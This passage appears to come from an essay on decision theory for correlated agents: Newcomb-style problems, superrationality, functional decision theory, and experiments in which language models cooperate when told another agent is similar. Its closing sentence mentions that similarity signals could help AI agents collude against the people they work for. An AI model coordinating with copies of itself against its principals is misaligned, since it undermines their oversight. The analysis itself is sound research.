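The objection applies equally to Arntzenius's and Joyce's defence of causal decision theory, since the *q* in the table above comes from *r*. The older version of the theory avoids the objection because it needs only a probability for the other agent's choice. But an agent using that version might have to ignore its own knowledge that agents like itself tend to choose alike.

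I don't think the objection defeats either side. People often predict their own choices, for example when they buy a train ticket for a trip they could still cancel. The 0.9 could also come from watching many similar pairs of agents, which doesn't require you to have an opinion about what you will do. The positions don't divide neatly into two camps either, since by 2012 Spohn had come to argue that causal decision theorists should take only one box.

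### Choosing for both agents at once

Another approach is to ask which way of deciding would be best if everyone who reasons like you used it. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality in his 1983 columns for *Scientific American*. He thought two perfect reasoners facing the same problem must reach the same answer, so they should both cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. When he asked 20 friends to play one, 14 defected.

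Agents who reason alike can sometimes do best by choosing at random. In one of Hofstadter's puzzles, 20 people can each send a telegram, and a sender wins a fortune only if nobody else sends one. If they all decide to send, or all decide not to, nobody wins. Each should instead send with probability 1/20, which gives a 38% chance that exactly one does.

Similarly, if both agents run the experiment with probability *p*, and their random devices are independent, each expects

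2*p*(1 − *p*) − 10*p*² = 2*p* − 12*p*²

This is highest at *p* = 1/12, where it is 1/12, or about 0.08. The gain depends on the agents acting independently. If their final acts were still correlated at 0.9, running with probability *p* would be worth −8.8*p*, so the best policy would be never to run. A shared coin that told one agent to run and the other to refrain would be better, worth 1 to each on average, but agents that can't communicate may not have one.

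A causal decision theorist would break this policy and run for certain, because if the other agent runs with probability 1/12, running is worth 2 − 12/12 = 1 on average. A superrational agent keeps to the policy because the other would reason the same way, so both would run and each would lose 10.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a related idea in *Functional Decision Theory*, first posted in 2017. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which may be running in several places at once, such as in your copy and in a predictor who simulates you. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results if it appeared everywhere the function is running. Such an agent takes one box and cooperates with a copy, but has no reason to stop smoking in the gene example, because the gene isn't computing the smoker's decision.

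Its best argument comes from Parfit's Hitchhiker, which Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* lists among the more natural relatives of Newcomb's. You are dying in a desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces will take you to town only if you are going to pay $1,000 once there. When you reach town, paying can't cause your rescue or give you evidence of it, because you already know you were rescued. Both causal and evidential decision theory therefore advise you not to pay. If you follow either one, the driver sees in your face that you won't pay and leaves you in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay, so the driver takes them to town and they survive.

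The same reasoning recommends taking only one box even when both boxes are transparent, so you can see the million and must leave the extra $1,000 behind. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* describes Greene's "success-first" approach, which judges decision theories by how well they serve people who follow them. It also recommends taking one transparent box, though many people find this absurd. The philosopher Schwarz found that few one-boxers in an undergraduate class reasoned like evidential decision theorists. Many relied on the value of being committed to one box, and agreed that their argument also applied to transparent boxes, where evidential decision theory says to take both.

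Functional decision theory also has a more practical problem. Nobody has given a satisfactory general account of when two physical systems compute the same function, or of what would follow if a function had a different output from its actual one. This matters little for exact copies, but it matters more for agents that are only similar, because they may share some steps of their reasoning and not others.

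Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, offer a simple way to handle degrees of similarity. Suppose that if you changed your strategy, the other would make the same change with probability *b*, and would otherwise carry on as before. They look for a strategy that neither agent would want to change on these terms. In the risky experiment, changing from *p* to *p*′ would be worth

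*p*′(2 − 12[*bp*′ + (1 − *b*)*p*])

and *p* itself is the best choice when

*p* = 1/(6(1 + *b*))

If the agents are unrelated, this is 1/6 (about 16.7%), the ordinary Nash equilibrium. If they are exact copies, it is 1/12 (about 8.3%), the superrational answer. When *b* is 0.9, it is about 8.8%. Kundu and colleagues present this as a model of how AI agents behave and don't claim it settles how an ideally rational agent should behave. A strict causal decision theorist would set *b* to 0 however similar the agents were.

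### When is the correlation real?

Exact copies in identical situations are the clearest case. Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which his double does whatever he does. He can kill a bird in the other half by throwing a stone in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as true causation for getting things done.

The choices of two copies of a language model are less closely linked, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Two copies may be equally likely to run an experiment and still choose differently. Whether one copy's choice is evidence about the other's then depends on what they already know about how models like them choose.

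Suppose you know only that your training produced either agents that run 95% of the time or agents that run 5% of the time, and both seem equally likely. If you run, you are probably the first kind, and so is your copy. The chance that it runs is then 90.5%, and running has an evidential value of about −8.9. Suppose instead that you have good records showing that agents like you run 5% of the time. Your own choice is then no further evidence about your copy, so the chance that it runs stays at 5% and running is worth +1.4, even to an evidential decision theorist.

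In both cases the two agents make the same choice 90.5% of the time, but in the second they do so only because both usually refrain. To tell whether your choice is evidence about the other's, you need to know whether the other is more likely to run when you run than when you refrain. A high rate of agreement is not enough to show this. The same is true of predictors. Someone who always predicts "two boxes" will be right 90% of the time if 90% of people take two, but your choice is no evidence about their prediction.

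The records would also become unreliable if agents used them to decide that running was safe. If every agent of your kind read that such agents run only 5% of the time and therefore ran, each would lose 10. An agent using functional decision theory would foresee this, because it asks what would happen if every copy drew the same conclusion.

Shared training can correlate the choices of agents that aren't copies, if it gives them the same habits for the kind of decision they face. Similarities such as writing style or opinions about films usually aren't enough to do this. Strangers facing the red and blue buttons may think like some of the other people pressing, but they have little idea how many.

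### Telling language models that they are alike

In August 2026, Kundu and colleagues reported an experiment testing whether language models respond to being told how similar another agent is to them. Nine models played a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 3 and the other got 0. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They also told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, using figures from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten responses for each decision.

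When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. The scores changed this for most of them:

| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | From never to always, with a sharp switch |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | From never to always, more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | From never to always |
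| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rose to 70% at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Never cooperated |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices throughout, cooperating slightly more as the score rose |

The six models in the first three rows reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Two copies of any of them, told that they were 100% similar, would get 2 points each, while two copies of GPT-5.4 mini would get 1 each. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.4 mini used the causal argument that defecting was better whatever the other player did, and concluded that two players who reasoned alike would both defect.

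The cooperating models mostly reasoned that cooperation would earn them more points. They rarely expressed concern for the total welfare of both players. Superrational arguments became more common as the similarity score rose, appearing in up to 96% of responses. In the researchers' theory, giving each player three extra points if the other cooperated lowered the similarity needed to justify cooperating from 50% to 20%. With these payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating at much lower scores.

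Part of the variation may come from how the models read the word "similar". Most took a score of 60% to mean that the other player would copy their choice with probability 0.6 and otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 1.2 and defecting 1. A few took it to mean that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which raises the value of defecting to 1.8. A model should cooperate above 50% on the first reading, but only above 75% on the second. The models' choices also changed when the researchers described the same scores as percentages of difference. Gemma then cooperated only at 0%, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

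The game closest to the risky experiment was chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either goes straight or swerves. If both go straight, each loses 10. Without information about similarity, most models swerved about 90% of the time, which is the equilibrium for independent players. With almost any similarity score, most of them swerved every time. But at a score of 0%, Gemma always went straight, apparently because it expected a completely different player to swerve. If two copies of Gemma received that score by mistake, they would crash every time.

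This is worrying because the models weren't good at judging whether a score meant anything. In another test, the researchers told them that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when it was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised it as noise, but even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when it reached 100%. (People can be just as superstitious. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.)

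The models also tended to overestimate how alike they were. When the researchers measured similarity by how often two models gave the same answers to very hard exam questions, the scores were low and the models nearly always defected, averaging 1.02 points. When the models instead rated how similar their answers and reasoning were on those questions, they gave high scores and averaged 1.62 points. They did earn more points, but the exam answers were poor evidence of how the other model would play.

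These results come from small or inexpensive models, with only ten responses per decision, so the percentages are rough. Other work suggests that the general pattern holds more widely. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. A model cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with its own as with a correlated copy of itself, so cooperation depended on the correlation rather than on identity. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* examined 276 pairs of models across eight games and found that pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more but produced less novel work.

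Models may not need to be given a similarity score. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found that agents which planned ahead consistently settled into cooperation in simple social dilemmas. The paper explains this with a model of an agent that is unsure how it makes its own decisions. The agent learns from experience whether its partner behaves similarly, then treats its own leaning towards cooperation as evidence that the partner will cooperate too. More capable models may be more open to such reasoning. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic's evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 found that greater capability went with more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

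Similar agents can cooperate without evidential reasoning. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study agents that choose a policy and then observe a number measuring how different their policies are. If one agent switched to a less cooperative policy, the number would change, and the other agent could respond by defecting. Mutual cooperation can therefore be a Nash equilibrium, which gives even a causal decision theorist reason to keep to it. This works only if the number depends on the policies. A false number could lead an agent to cooperate with a partner that means to exploit it, and an accurate one could help similar agents collude against the people they work for.
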